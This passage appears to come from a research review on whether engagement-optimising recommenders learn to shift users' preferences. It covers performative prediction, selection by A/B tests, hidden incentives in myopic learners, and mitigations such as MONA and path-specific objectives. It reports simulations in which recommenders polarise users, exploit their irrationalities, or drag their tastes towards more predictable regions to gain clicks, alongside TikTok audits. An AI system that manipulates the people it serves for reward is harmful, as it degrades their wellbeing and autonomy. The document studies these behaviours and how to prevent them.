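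Reinforcement learning gives the clip credit for all of Ruth's later engagement and needs a lot of data to average out the noise. Cai and colleagues, whose Kuaishou system learns from return visits, add immediate feedback to guide the training. At Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, 2026) looked for behaviour within a session that predicts later use. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became active on three or more days in each of the next two weeks. Given one person who made this change and one who did not, their model identified which was which 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best predictors were saving images and exploring deeply from one image to related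 ones, so Pinterest now rewards its rankers for recommendations that lead to this behaviour.

A ranker trained this way optimises engagement only up to the end of the session or day. It could still learn to cause a slow change in users if the change begins with a burst of saves in that period, but not if the change shows up only in next month's visits.

The search is much easier when the effect is large. In the worked example, the required sample is about $44/p^2$ per arm, so detecting the effect of a clip that changes one viewer in ten takes only about 4,400 observations per arm. A neural network can also pool evidence from thousands of similar clips and millions of similar viewers. But if it takes ten council clips in a row to change Ruth, and the app picks one at random 1% of the time, it will try the full sequence about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. Training is therefore most likely to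 find changes that are large, quick and common to many people, or gradual changes in which each step already increases the reward a little.

### Exploiting Ruth without changing her

The incentive to predict can be enough to harm users. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that picks one video a day from a thousand. Each video has five features that match a viewer's preferences to some degree, such as genre and storyline, and five that work on her irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers. The probability that she watches to the end is

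$$e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2}$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and her preferences, and $\Delta_p$ is the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses. She benefits only from a match with her preferences. Her reward for watching is $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$, with zero representing whatever else she would have done with the time.

The greedy system always chooses the video the viewer is most likely to finish. When it had complete information about its viewers, they finished about 77% of the videos, but their average reward was around −2.4, so they would have been better off doing something else. When a system instead chose the videos that best fitted their preferences, viewers finished only 46% of them, but their average reward was about +3. A greedy system that started with information only about people's preferences served them relatively well at first, then got worse as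 it learned their weaknesses from what they watched.

The result follows largely from the model's assumptions that tricks are as effective as real appeal and have no value to the viewer. But nobody's preferences or irrationalities change during the simulation, and the system plans no further ahead than the current video. A platform could therefore remove every incentive to change Ruth by switching to a myopic recommender and still leave her worse off.

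### Retraining on people the system has changed

A myopic recommender can still shift users through feedback. Suppose Ruth would want football 20% of the time if the app never showed her any, and every ten percentage points of football in her feed raise that figure by five points. Each month, engineers retrain the app to match the share of football she currently wants. If her feed starts at 20% football, she comes to want 30%. The next version shows her 30%, which raises the share she wants to 35%. Further retraining moves it towards 40%, double the share she would want if she saw none, even though each version is only fitted to the latest data.

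Performative prediction is the study of predictions that influence what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced the mathematical framework. In a later survey, two of its creators, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. A feed with 40% football is stable in this sense, since Ruth's behaviour gives the engineers no reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner think "echo chambers" is an apt metaphor for this kind of stability.

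Retraining reaches a stable point if people's behaviour responds weakly enough to the model. In Ruth's case, this means that ten more points of football add fewer than ten points to her appetite for it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of ordinary online learning algorithms reaches stability without any such condition.

But a stable model need not be the one that performs best once people have responded to it. To show why, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error of a new model $\theta$, which replaces a current model $\phi$, into two parts:

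$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta))-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

$\mathcal D(\phi)$ is the data people produce under the current model, and $\mathcal D(\theta)$ is the data they would produce under the new one. A company can reduce error by fitting the model to people as they are, or by changing people so that the model fits them better. Ordinary retraining minimises only the learning term. Ruth's growing taste for football played no part in the choice of any version, so it is a by-product shift.

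How much a platform could gain from steering its users depends on its power over them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple economic model in which personalisation increases this power, while competition between two perfectly interchangeable services eliminates it. Feeds are rarely perfectly interchangeable, since a user's friends and viewing history may be on one app and not the other.

None of this shows that feedback loops have large effects in practice. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the evidence for the first three ideas as mixed and criticises the literature for defining them differently in almost every paper.

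### Selection by A/B test

A/B tests can favour changes in users that raise engagement, which retraining does not do. Suppose a company tries twenty settings of a myopic ranker, and one of them happens to show every user a single council clip. Let $p$ be 1 in 100, and let each person watch a thousand more videos during a two-week test. That setting loses 0.1 clicks per user at the start and gains 3 later, an increase of about 0.6% on a base of 500. It clearly wins the test, so the company launches it. The company has then chosen the setting because of what people did after it changed them, even though the ranker is myopic and no employee thought about changing anyone.

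A/B tests can select for changing users only if the versions differ in how they change people, the change affects the company's metrics before the test ends, and the effect is large enough to distinguish from noise. The last two conditions rule out many slow or subtle changes. A/B tests also provide much weaker selection than training does, because each test yields a few numbers about a whole version, while training adjusts a model after every batch of data. But random assignment solves the credit assignment problem for the version as a whole, so the company can pick the version that performs better without knowing which clip made the difference.

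*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to decide whether such a process influences people in a goal-directed way. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only when taken together with the process that created it. Similarly, Ruth's ranker would keep showing the council clip even if the clip stopped making people more engaged, but the company would then have picked another setting. The ranker and the A/B tests together therefore count as an agent.

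Companies use this outer loop to pursue goals that their models can't learn directly. At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues set the ranking score's weights outside the model, choosing weights that improve retention while leaving immediate engagement roughly unchanged. One of their additions gives extra weight to engagement with images unlike anything the user has liked before, because they believe retention depends partly on people finding new uses for the app. In a live test, the share of weekly users with two or more such uses rose by 0.18%. This is a mild and possibly welcome case of a company rewarding a recommender for changing what people use the app for, because it expects the change to bring them back.

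The loop can also work against bad changes. Pinterest tried penalising images that people open and quickly abandon. The main feed's metrics improved, but Pinterest found over a longer period that less active users were returning less often, so it adjusted the penalty for them.

Google has begun to automate the search for improvements to its recommenders. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes language-model agents that propose changes to YouTube's watch-page ranker, which is trained with reinforcement learning. A fast loop screens the proposals on existing data, and a slow loop tests those that pass on live users against the company's main business metrics. The agents' improvements to the YouTube-wide metric were on average larger than those from 64% of recent launches by human engineers. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that tune the score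 weights in Google Discover, a personalised content feed. These agents run A/B tests, record which settings helped and use those records in the next round, balancing engagement, diversity and long-term retention.

These systems make outer-loop selection more like training. *AgentX* (2026) says the reward signal in industrial recommendation "lives in delayed online A/B feedback". An agent that reads thousands of such results could notice that settings with more council clips do well after a week, and propose more such settings, without any concept of how the clips affect people. The number of trials still limits what the agent can learn. *RecHarness* (2026) warns that each trial is costly and noisy, and that agents left to explore freely have a low success rate.

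### Taking the incentive away

The simplest remedy is to make the recommender myopic, so that it optimises only immediate clicks and never sacrifices them to change the user for later gain. This leaves clickbait, exploitation and retraining effects in place, and loses the benefits of planning ahead. *MONA* (2025) proposes a compromise for AI agents in general. The agent optimises only its immediate reward, but part of that reward is an overseer's judgement of whether the action will help in the long run. Because the foresight comes from the overseer, training gives the agent no incentive to learn long-term strategies that the overseer wouldn't approve of. On a large feed, people could not judge every recommendation, so the overseer would have to be another model. If engineers trained that model to predict retention, its approval would again reward the recommender for changing users.

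Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. If council clips change Ruth, the prediction stays the same, so the system gains nothing by changing her. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how the model is trained. Companies usually train click predictors on past behaviour, including that of people whom earlier recommendations had already changed. Such a model may predict that a run of council clips will get many clicks because it changes viewers. Everitt and colleagues had anticipated this, and suggested training the model on how many clicks each post would get if the app offered it on its own.

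Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Designers mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning it is easy to manipulate and hard to say what it should be like. The system earns reward only for effects that don't pass through that part. In one of their examples, an agent can reach an ice cream before it melts by pushing someone off a short path into a river. With a path-specific objective, the agent walks the long way round, but takes the short path if the person has already fallen in.

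The designers would mark Ruth's preferences as delicate and score each choice as though those preferences had developed under some default feed. If that default leaves her in state A, the council clip scores $0.4 + 0.5(T-1)$ instead of $0.4 + (T-1)(0.5+0.3p)$. This new score is always 0.1 less than the score for showing bread. If she becomes interested in the council for other reasons, the system can still respond.

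The calculation requires knowing how Ruth would have developed under a feed she never saw. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments can't generally establish this beyond a single step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Designers must also decide which states are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues protected preferences but not loyalty to the platform, because they considered it fair to earn loyalty through good service.

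Even a perfect path-specific objective removes only the incentive to change users, and their preferences may change anyway. In a content simulation borrowed from Krueger and colleagues, the method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. A recommender that chose at random also caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

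Researchers have also not agreed on what a system should do for someone whose preferences may change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious. If the app serves only Ruth's original preferences, it may hold her to them after she has good reason to change them. If it may act only in ways that every possible version of her would prefer to no action, a single version that dislikes council clips can prevent the app from showing them at all.

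Finally, all these remedies apply to the ranker's objective, not to the company's choice among rankers. If a platform trains twenty path-specific recommenders and uses A/B tests to keep the one with the best retention, it can still select for changes in users that the remedies don't prevent.

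## What do simulations of preference shift show?

Because researchers write the users in a simulation, they can see what each user wants and rerun the same year with a different feed. A platform can record what real users watch, but it can't do either of these things. The researchers also have to decide in advance how preferences change, and that decision can determine much of the result. So for each simulation, it matters which parts the researchers built in and which parts the algorithm learned.

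### Drift that no system planned

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user with a number for her interest in each of 100 items. She clicks on an item half the time if her interest in it is 0, 73% of the time if it is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 2. At each step, a recommender shows her five items. If she clicks on one, her interest in it changes by a small amount, $\delta$, which differs between items. If she doesn't click on it, her interest changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. For about half the items $\delta$ is positive, so clicking increases her interest, and for the rest it is negative, so clicking reduces her interest.

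With the largest possible $\delta$, 0.01, a user whose interest is 1 needs about 160 showings, on average, to reach 2. Her interest then keeps rising, because it grows faster the more often she clicks, and the model has no mechanism that returns it to its starting level. Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if it can move arbitrarily far from where it started. They prove that, under mild conditions, interest in any item a system shows indefinitely is degenerate. The conditions are roughly that interest above some level always has a chance of rising further, and interest below that level always has a chance of falling further.

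They compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps:

- one that chooses at random
- an "oracle", which knows the user's true interests and shows her current top five
- an "optimal oracle", which shows the five items with the largest $\delta$
- two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and upper confidence bound, which learn from clicks while trying out unfamiliar items.

All five systems changed the user's interests. The optimal oracle did so fastest by far, followed by the oracle, Thompson sampling, upper confidence bound and random choice. With every system except the random one, both the feed and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items.

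The two oracles have complete information, so the difference between them comes from how they use it. The ordinary oracle considers only immediate clicks. The optimal oracle gives up some clicks now to show items whose appeal will grow, which maximises clicks in the long run. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) points out more generally that performative prediction leaves out how predictions are turned into actions, and that different ways of choosing items from the same estimates can affect people differently.

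Making the oracle less accurate by adding noise to its ranking slowed the drift only when the noise was large. A little noise sped it up, because the oracle then happened to show items with a larger $\delta$. A steady supply of new items was better at slowing drift under the learning algorithms, since no single item then stayed on the screen for long, but drift continued under both oracles.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that users' own dynamics determine whether their interests run away, and that a recommender can only speed this up or slow it down. The simulation can't test that conclusion, because it assumes users who run away. The paper also gives a simpler rule that shows how much depends on this assumption:

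$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the user's interest after $t$ showings. If $k$ is positive, her interest generally grows without limit. If $k$ is between −2 and 0, it settles at $-b/k$. Ruth's taste for football in the retraining example follows this rule with $k = -0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, so it stopped at 40%.

### More clicks, but a smaller share on favourites

*Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) simulates recommenders that are closer to those that companies use. Before recommendations begin, each simulated user scores every document individually. These scores count as her initial preferences and determine her favourites. After the recommender has trained and interacted with her, the researchers measure how many documents she clicks on, what share of those clicks goes to favourites, and how far her scores have moved. They run four versions of the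 simulation, two with hand-written rules for users' behaviour and two with behaviour models learned from data.

Some of the recommenders scored each document separately. Others were rerankers, which compare the documents in a list with one another, as the last pass does in Ruth's video app. Rerankers got more clicks, but a smaller share of those clicks went to favourites. In a case study, the reranker exploited comparison bias, people's tendency to choose something after seeing similar but worse alternatives in the same list. A reranker could get Ruth to click on a mediocre bread video by showing her two dull ones first, which would exploit her without changing her in any lasting way.

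Zhu and colleagues also studied recommendations made over several rounds, and found that systems that took account of users' recent behaviour changed users' preferences more than systems that did not. A recommender trained on logs from a more manipulative system generally became more manipulative, which suggests that manipulative behaviour can carry over from one version of a feed to the next.

Zhu and colleagues use "manipulative" in a weak sense, however. They say that a recommender manipulates preferences if users click on more documents but a smaller proportion of those are ones they initially favoured. Suppose Ruth used to click on ten videos a day, eight of them favourites, and now clicks on fifteen, nine of them favourites. Her share of favourites has fallen from 80% to 60%, though she clicks on more of them than before and may enjoy the other six videos. Carroll, Chan and colleagues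 criticise work that equates manipulation with "any significant change in preference", and a measure based on initial favourites has a similar problem because it can't distinguish a user who was tricked from one who discovered something.

### How a short-sighted learner can end up planning

Companies' A/B tests can, in principle, favour recommenders that change people, even when each recommender is myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated a similar effect in very small simulated worlds. They call an incentive "hidden" from a learner if the learner would not learn to act on it, even with unlimited capacity and training. They asked whether changing the training method could reveal such an incentive to the learner without changing the objective.

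In one test, a learner guesses two noisy numbers, and the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. The learner can therefore accept a worse guess now to make the next round easier to predict, much as Russell's recommender would make its users more predictable.

Another test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

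| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current round's reward but subtracts 1 from the next round's. Permanent defection therefore yields −0.5 a round, while permanent cooperation yields 0. A truly myopic learner should still defect, because it considers only the current round. Cooperating is like showing Ruth the council clip, which loses some clicks tonight but gains more later.

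Learners trained in the ordinary way to maximise only the current reward almost always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and varies their learning rates. With large populations, the learners often cooperated instead. Each still trained only on its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate did better between replacements and so were copied more often.

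Planning also appeared without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action, five times with the discount factor at 0, which should have made it ignore future rewards. In three runs it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. The learner usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when the reward was higher. It therefore estimated a higher value for cooperating, even though the extra reward came from the previous move. Setting a recommender's discount factor to zero therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be myopic.

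In the paper's simulated news service, each type of user has a set of interests and a level of loyalty. Seeing an article on a topic always increases a user's interest in that topic, and users return more often if they like the top article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. Under population-based training, it became accurate sooner than under ordinary training. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and drove away all but one type of user more quickly.

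Krueger and colleagues stress that some change happens in their simulation "by construction". They found that selection through population-based training added to this change, but only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Below that level, it caused less change than ordinary training. The added change also required users' loyalty to shift faster than their interests.

Population-based training selects much more strongly than a typical A/B test does. In the news simulation, it ran every ten steps and copied the successful networks themselves. Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the world so that one learner's investment benefits another. It worked well in the two small tests but not in the news simulation.

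### Polarise first, then satisfy

Planning was a side effect of selection in the news simulation, but *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans, gives the recommender a long horizon from the start. It makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and receives a reward for every click. Its only inputs are how often it has shown each source and how often the user has clicked.

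The simulation's five users are a strong and a moderate left-winger, a centrist, and a moderate and a strong right-winger. The strong left-winger begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a post from each of the other sources. Seeing a post from the opposing side raises a partisan user's chance of clicking on posts from her own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, though they simplified it a lot.

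With left-wing users, the recommender learned a strategy with three stages. It first showed mostly left-wing and centrist posts to identify the type of user. It then showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on. For roughly the second half of the session, it showed them mainly left-wing posts, and by then they had become more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used similar strategies on partisan users who had not been part of its training. The centrist user did not become more engaged after seeing posts from either side, and the recommender showed her centrist posts throughout. This difference is some evidence that the recommender was responding to the effect of its recommendations rather than following an arbitrary routine.

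By a rough calculation, 30 left-wing posts would get about 12 clicks from the strong left-winger if her tastes never changed. If the recommender showed her eight right-wing posts first, those would get only 0.8 clicks, so she would have to click on more than 51% of the 22 left-wing posts that followed for the strategy to gain clicks overall. She would do so if each right-wing post raised her click rate on left-wing posts by two percentage points. If each raised it by a tenth of a point, the recommender would need about 300 further posts to recover the 2.4 clicks it had given up, and the change in her tastes would have to last that long.

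Even in this favourable world, Kasirzadeh and Evans's system earned only slightly more reward than a simple rule that recommends at random for the first ten posts and then sticks to whichever source has done best. They find this worrying, because training repeatedly arrived at the polarising strategy when a much less polarising one was almost as good. It also means that a platform in this position could give up the polarising strategy and lose little reward. But the simple rule isn't harmless, because about a third of its first ten posts come from the side a partisan user opposes.

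Kasirzadeh and Evans used a basic form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best strategy, because a deep neural network might have settled on a good strategy that did not change users. Their experiment therefore shows that polarising users is an optimal strategy in their simulation and that trial and error can find it. It is weaker evidence about whether the much larger networks on real platforms would find that strategy among billions of users and videos.

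Sparr's *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) builds on this work but studies deliberate manipulation, using systems that earn extra rewards for shifting people's political beliefs. Sparr says the thesis is not meant to prove that this is happening, or even that it is possible with current methods. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, attributes the problem to a feedback loop between users' behaviour and how visible a ranking algorithm makes posts. In their economic model, boosting posts that get likes and reshares amplifies misinformation and polarisation.

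### Tastes on a circle

The most direct simulated test of the fourth claim is in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, where Carroll and colleagues compared a myopic recommender with a long-horizon one.

They represent a user's preference as a direction on a circle, from 0 to 360 degrees. Every item also has a direction, and the engagement it produces is the cosine of the angle between the two. An item that exactly matches the user's preference therefore scores 1, one at right angles scores 0, and one in the opposite direction scores −1. The chance that a user with preference $u$ chooses item $x$ from feed $s$ is

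$$P(x \mid s,u) \propto P(s=x)\, e^{\beta\, x\cdot u}$$

where $P(s=x)$ is the item's share of the feed and $x\cdot u$ is the engagement it would produce. The number $\beta$ determines how consistently the user chooses what suits her. It has one peak of 1 at 80 degrees and another of 4 at 270 degrees. Given equal amounts of a perfect match and an item at right angles to her taste, a user at 80 degrees would choose the match 73% of the time, and a user at 270 degrees 98% of the time. From a feed with equal amounts of everything, they would get average engagement of about 0.45 and 0.86. The simulation thus builds in the second step of Russell's argument, that predictable people are more rewarding to serve.

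Users' tastes start at around 130 degrees on the circle. Users expect future feeds to contain more of whatever is most common in the current one, and their tastes drift towards those that such feeds would satisfy, though they still give most weight to their present tastes. A recommender can therefore draw users towards one part of the circle by filling the feed with items from it. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule for how tastes change from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

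At each step, the recommender picks one of six feeds, each centred on a different part of the circle. The myopic and long-horizon versions use the same learning algorithm and kind of network, and differ only in the discount factor, which is 0 for the myopic version and 0.99 for the long-horizon version. The long-horizon version moved users strongly towards the region around 270 degrees and concentrated them there. The myopic version moved them in the same direction, but much less.

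The long-horizon system produced total engagement of 7.49, 31% more than the myopic system's 5.71. Measured against the users' original preferences, however, the items they chose scored 1.99 with the myopic system and −0.08 with the long-horizon one. Items picked at random would score about zero, so by this measure users did no better with the long-horizon system than with random items.

Since the two systems differ only in the weight they give to later engagement, the extra shift is evidence for the fourth claim within this simulated world. The myopic system's smaller shift is a by-product. But Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that not all real settings will have this property. They put a rewarding region within the system's reach and gave users tastes that follow the feed.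 The experiment therefore shows that such a system is possible, but doesn't measure how common such systems are.

It also provides little evidence about whether recommenders learn to model people. To speed up training, the researchers gave the system running estimates of each user's preferences, calculated with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked. The political recommender did have to infer its users' leanings from clicks, but it had only three sources to choose from.

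### Paying a recommender to leave people alone

Carroll and colleagues also estimate "natural preference shifts", to allow for changes that would have happened anyway. Ideally, these would be the changes a person would go through if she could take in everything on the platform. Since nobody can do that, they instead use the changes that happen when a recommender chooses content at random.

Initial preferences and natural shifts are both examples of what they call safe shifts. These are paths that the designers trust not to be especially harmful, so a recommender that takes users far from them deserves a closer look. To measure the distance, Carroll and colleagues take the items that the user actually chose and compare the engagement they produced with the engagement they would have produced if her preferences had followed the safe path:

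$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t\cdot u_t - x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $u_t$ is her actual preference at step $t$ and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is her preference on the safe path. The distance is large if she likes what she gets only because the system has changed her preferences.

Subtracting these distances from the reward leads to a simple objective for training. The system earns the sum of three scores for each item, based on the user's current preferences, her initial preferences and the preferences she would have had with a random feed:

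$$\mathbb{E}\left[x_t\cdot u_t + \nu_1\, x_t\cdot u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{random}}\right]$$

In the experiments, the three scores have equal weight. The system can still benefit from a change in the user, but it now loses reward if the items that suit her new tastes would not have suited her old or natural tastes.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
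|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalised long-horizon system kept users much closer to both safe paths. Its high total is not very informative, because its training maximised that total. The drop in engagement is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call it slight, but the system's engagement of 5.28 is 30% below the unpenalised system's and 8% below even the ordinary myopic system's. A company like Kuaishou, which tracks far smaller changes, would need some reason other than its usual metrics to accept such a drop.

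The natural baseline is also debatable. In the simulation, a random feed changed users' preferences too, moving them towards the region around 80 degrees. Carroll and colleagues treat that shift as safe, but it still comes from seeing a particular mix of content. Simulated users also have to choose something from every feed. If Ruth's app showed her random videos, she would probably close it, and her tastes would then depend on whatever she did instead.

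A company that wanted to use this method would have to estimate its users' preferences, which are known directly only in a simulation. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate them from 7,500 simulated histories of feeds and choices. They gave it a model of how choices depend on preferences, but not of how preferences change. When they used the network to evaluate recommenders, it ranked the penalised and unpenalised long-horizon systems correctly, but it made the unpenalised one look much safer than it was. It estimated that system's score by natural preferences at 2.05, when the true score was −1.09.

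This error would matter in practice because it hides harm in the kind of system the test is supposed to catch. One likely cause is that the histories came from feeds that were mostly random or nearly so, and therefore included few users whom a recommender had systematically pushed in one direction. A platform's logs could have a similar gap if the platform had never run a strongly long-horizon system.

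### Users who get bored

Most of these models assume that exposure strengthens interest, at least for some content. *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (Knight, 2026) describes an economic model that instead assumes enjoyment follows an inverted U, rising as people get used to an unfamiliar style and falling once too much exposure makes it stale.

In this model a platform can fail because it changes its users too little. If a style takes years to grow on people and an A/B test lasts a few weeks or months, the platform will drop the style before anyone has learned to like it. Knight imagines a modern algorithm testing early hip-hop on listeners who are used to disco and funk. It would correctly predict low engagement and stop promoting the music, so the platform would never learn that those listeners might have come to love it. A platform that understands how tastes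 develop will still fail this way if it evaluates its choices over too short a period.

The platform can also treat a user's boredom as a sign of low quality. Suppose Ruth watches 40% of the football clips in her feed because she has seen too many, but would watch 70% after a month's break. If she watches 35% of everything else, the app keeps showing her football and correctly predicting that she will watch 40%. Because she never gets a break, the app collects no data showing that she would watch more after one. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium. PsyPost's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* describes a simulated version in which the algorithm alternates between a good item that the user has grown sick of and a poor one, without accounting for how a rest would restore the good item's appeal.

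Moderate prediction errors make Knight's simulated listeners better off, because they hear overplayed music less and unfamiliar music more. Too much error hurts them, because the recommendations stop reflecting what they like. Jiang and colleagues found that a little noise could make matters worse, but the users in their model never tire of items they increasingly like. Knight advises platforms to evaluate recommendations over longer periods, but the same change made the recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation much more manipulative. A longer horizon could lead a recommender to broaden Ruth's tastes if she gets bored easily, or to narrow them if she grows more devoted to whatever she sees.

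## Do recommenders pick up users' moods and vulnerabilities?

Carroll and colleagues gave their simulated recommender running estimates of each user's tastes, but Ruth's app has to work from what she does on the screen and details such as the time of day. It can treat her low evenings differently from her cheerful ones only if it detects some sign of her mood in that data.

Someone who says that an app "knows" she is sad could mean any of these:

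- The company's software gives her an explicit mood label. Engineers have defined a category such as "sad", and a program assigns people to it.
- The model has an internal representation that correlates with her mood. Some of the numbers it computes from her history tend to rise when she is low, although nobody designed them to.
- The feed merely follows her past viewing. She lingered on sad videos yesterday, so she gets more of them today.

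A recommender that internally represented a user's mood would be modelling humans in the thick sense, but it needs only the thin kind to follow past viewing. Ruth would have trouble telling which kind her app uses, because either way it shows her sad videos when she is sad.

### How viewing time can give away a mood

Suppose that one evening in five is a low one for people like Ruth, and that their mood affects which videos they watch to the end. (The numbers are invented.)

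| Chance of finishing | Cheerful evening | Low evening |
|---|---|---|
| A sad song | 10% | 60% |
| A football clip | 50% | 20% |
| A clip about insomnia | 5% | 30% |

The app has millions of viewing histories but not the column headings, and its task is to predict whether each person will finish the next video. At the start of the evening, its best forecast is a 20% chance that Ruth will finish a sad song. After she finishes one and skips a football clip, the probability that this is a low evening rises from 20% to 71% by Bayes' rule, and the forecast for another sad song rises to 45%. The forecast for the insomnia clip rises from 10% to 23%, even though she has never watched a clip about insomnia.

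A neural network doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but it can better predict what she will watch next if it computes and uses some number that goes up after sad songs and skipped football. Training therefore pushes it towards doing so, even if the engineers only asked for better forecasts of viewing time. A myopic system would learn this as easily as a long-horizon one.

The same number would also rise for a singer looking for material, or for someone who had left her phone playing in another room, because it predicts viewing and mood is only one cause of viewing. The forecast for insomnia clips might rise only because the same people tend to watch both kinds of video, even if nothing in the model tracks how anyone feels. Finding out whether the model tracks mood would require asking people how they feel and looking inside the model. Studies that use automated accounts can't do either,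 but they can show how closely a feed follows viewing time.

### Accounts that do nothing but watch

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal used more than a hundred automated accounts to study TikTok's feed. Marketing Magazine's *How TikTok's algorithm works* reproduces the Journal's description of one, kentucky_96, which lingered on sad videos. After about 80 videos, the app began to offer more about love and break-ups. The bot swiped past those and lingered on videos about depression and anxiety. By video 224, after about 36 minutes of viewing, mental health had overtaken relationships, and from then on 93% of the videos were about sadness or depression, according to 9to5Mac. The early shift to love and break-ups suggests that the system tried related topics and dropped the ones that didn't hold attention.

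Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) added control groups. It set up 40 automated TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-olds in the United States and Kenya, though TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan ones before the end. Each account scrolled for just under an hour a day for ten days, and watched a video twice if its description contained a term from the account's list. Some accounts had mental-health terms, while the controls had general interests such as animals and comedy. After five or six hours, almost half of the videos shown to the mental-health accounts were potentially harmful content about mental health, roughly ten times what the controls received. Reviewers checked 540 videos by hand and found that the harmful share rose from 17% in the first hour to 44% in the tenth. The sample was too small for statistical tests.

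Amnesty's follow-up in France, *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), separated the TikTok feed's response to past viewing from the effect of what an account did next. A researcher first ran an account by hand, watching videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipping the rest. New accounts then replayed portions of that viewing history, waited half an hour and collected at least 201 recommendations each without sending any more signals. When sad videos that had been watched made up 4.9% of the replayed history, sad videos made up almost 13% of the recommendations. At 7.6%, the figure was 16%. These percentages count videos, not minutes, and the original account spent much longer on sad videos than on the ones it skipped, so they don't show that TikTok overreacted to a small amount of interest. The response to videos about self-harm was weaker. Piotr Sapiezynski, who analysed the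 data, stressed in Northeastern University's write-up of the work that the accounts had not liked, shared or subscribed to anything.

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) examined whether TikTok distinguishes between someone expressing distress and someone looking for help. In January 2026, the researchers ran 30 new accounts for a week. On the first day, they used half of the accounts to search for phrases about feeling lonely and depressed, and the other half to search for advice. They then used a language model to view 40 videos a day on each account and select which ones to linger on.

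Mental-health videos made up about 45% of the feed for accounts that lingered on them, whichever search the accounts had started with. The share was 11–13% for accounts that skipped such videos and 16–20% for those that watched every video for about seven seconds. The first day's search did affect which kind of mental-health videos the lingering accounts got. Those that had searched for help got more supportive videos than harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress got more harmful videos than supportive ones.

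Jamie and colleagues conclude that TikTok treats distress and help-seeking as broadly the same. Their design makes this hard to judge, because the accounts lingered on both supportive and harmful videos. A person who wanted only support would presumably skip some of the harmful videos, and the feed might then separate the two kinds. The result is better evidence that an account's viewing affects its feed much more than its initial stated preferences do.

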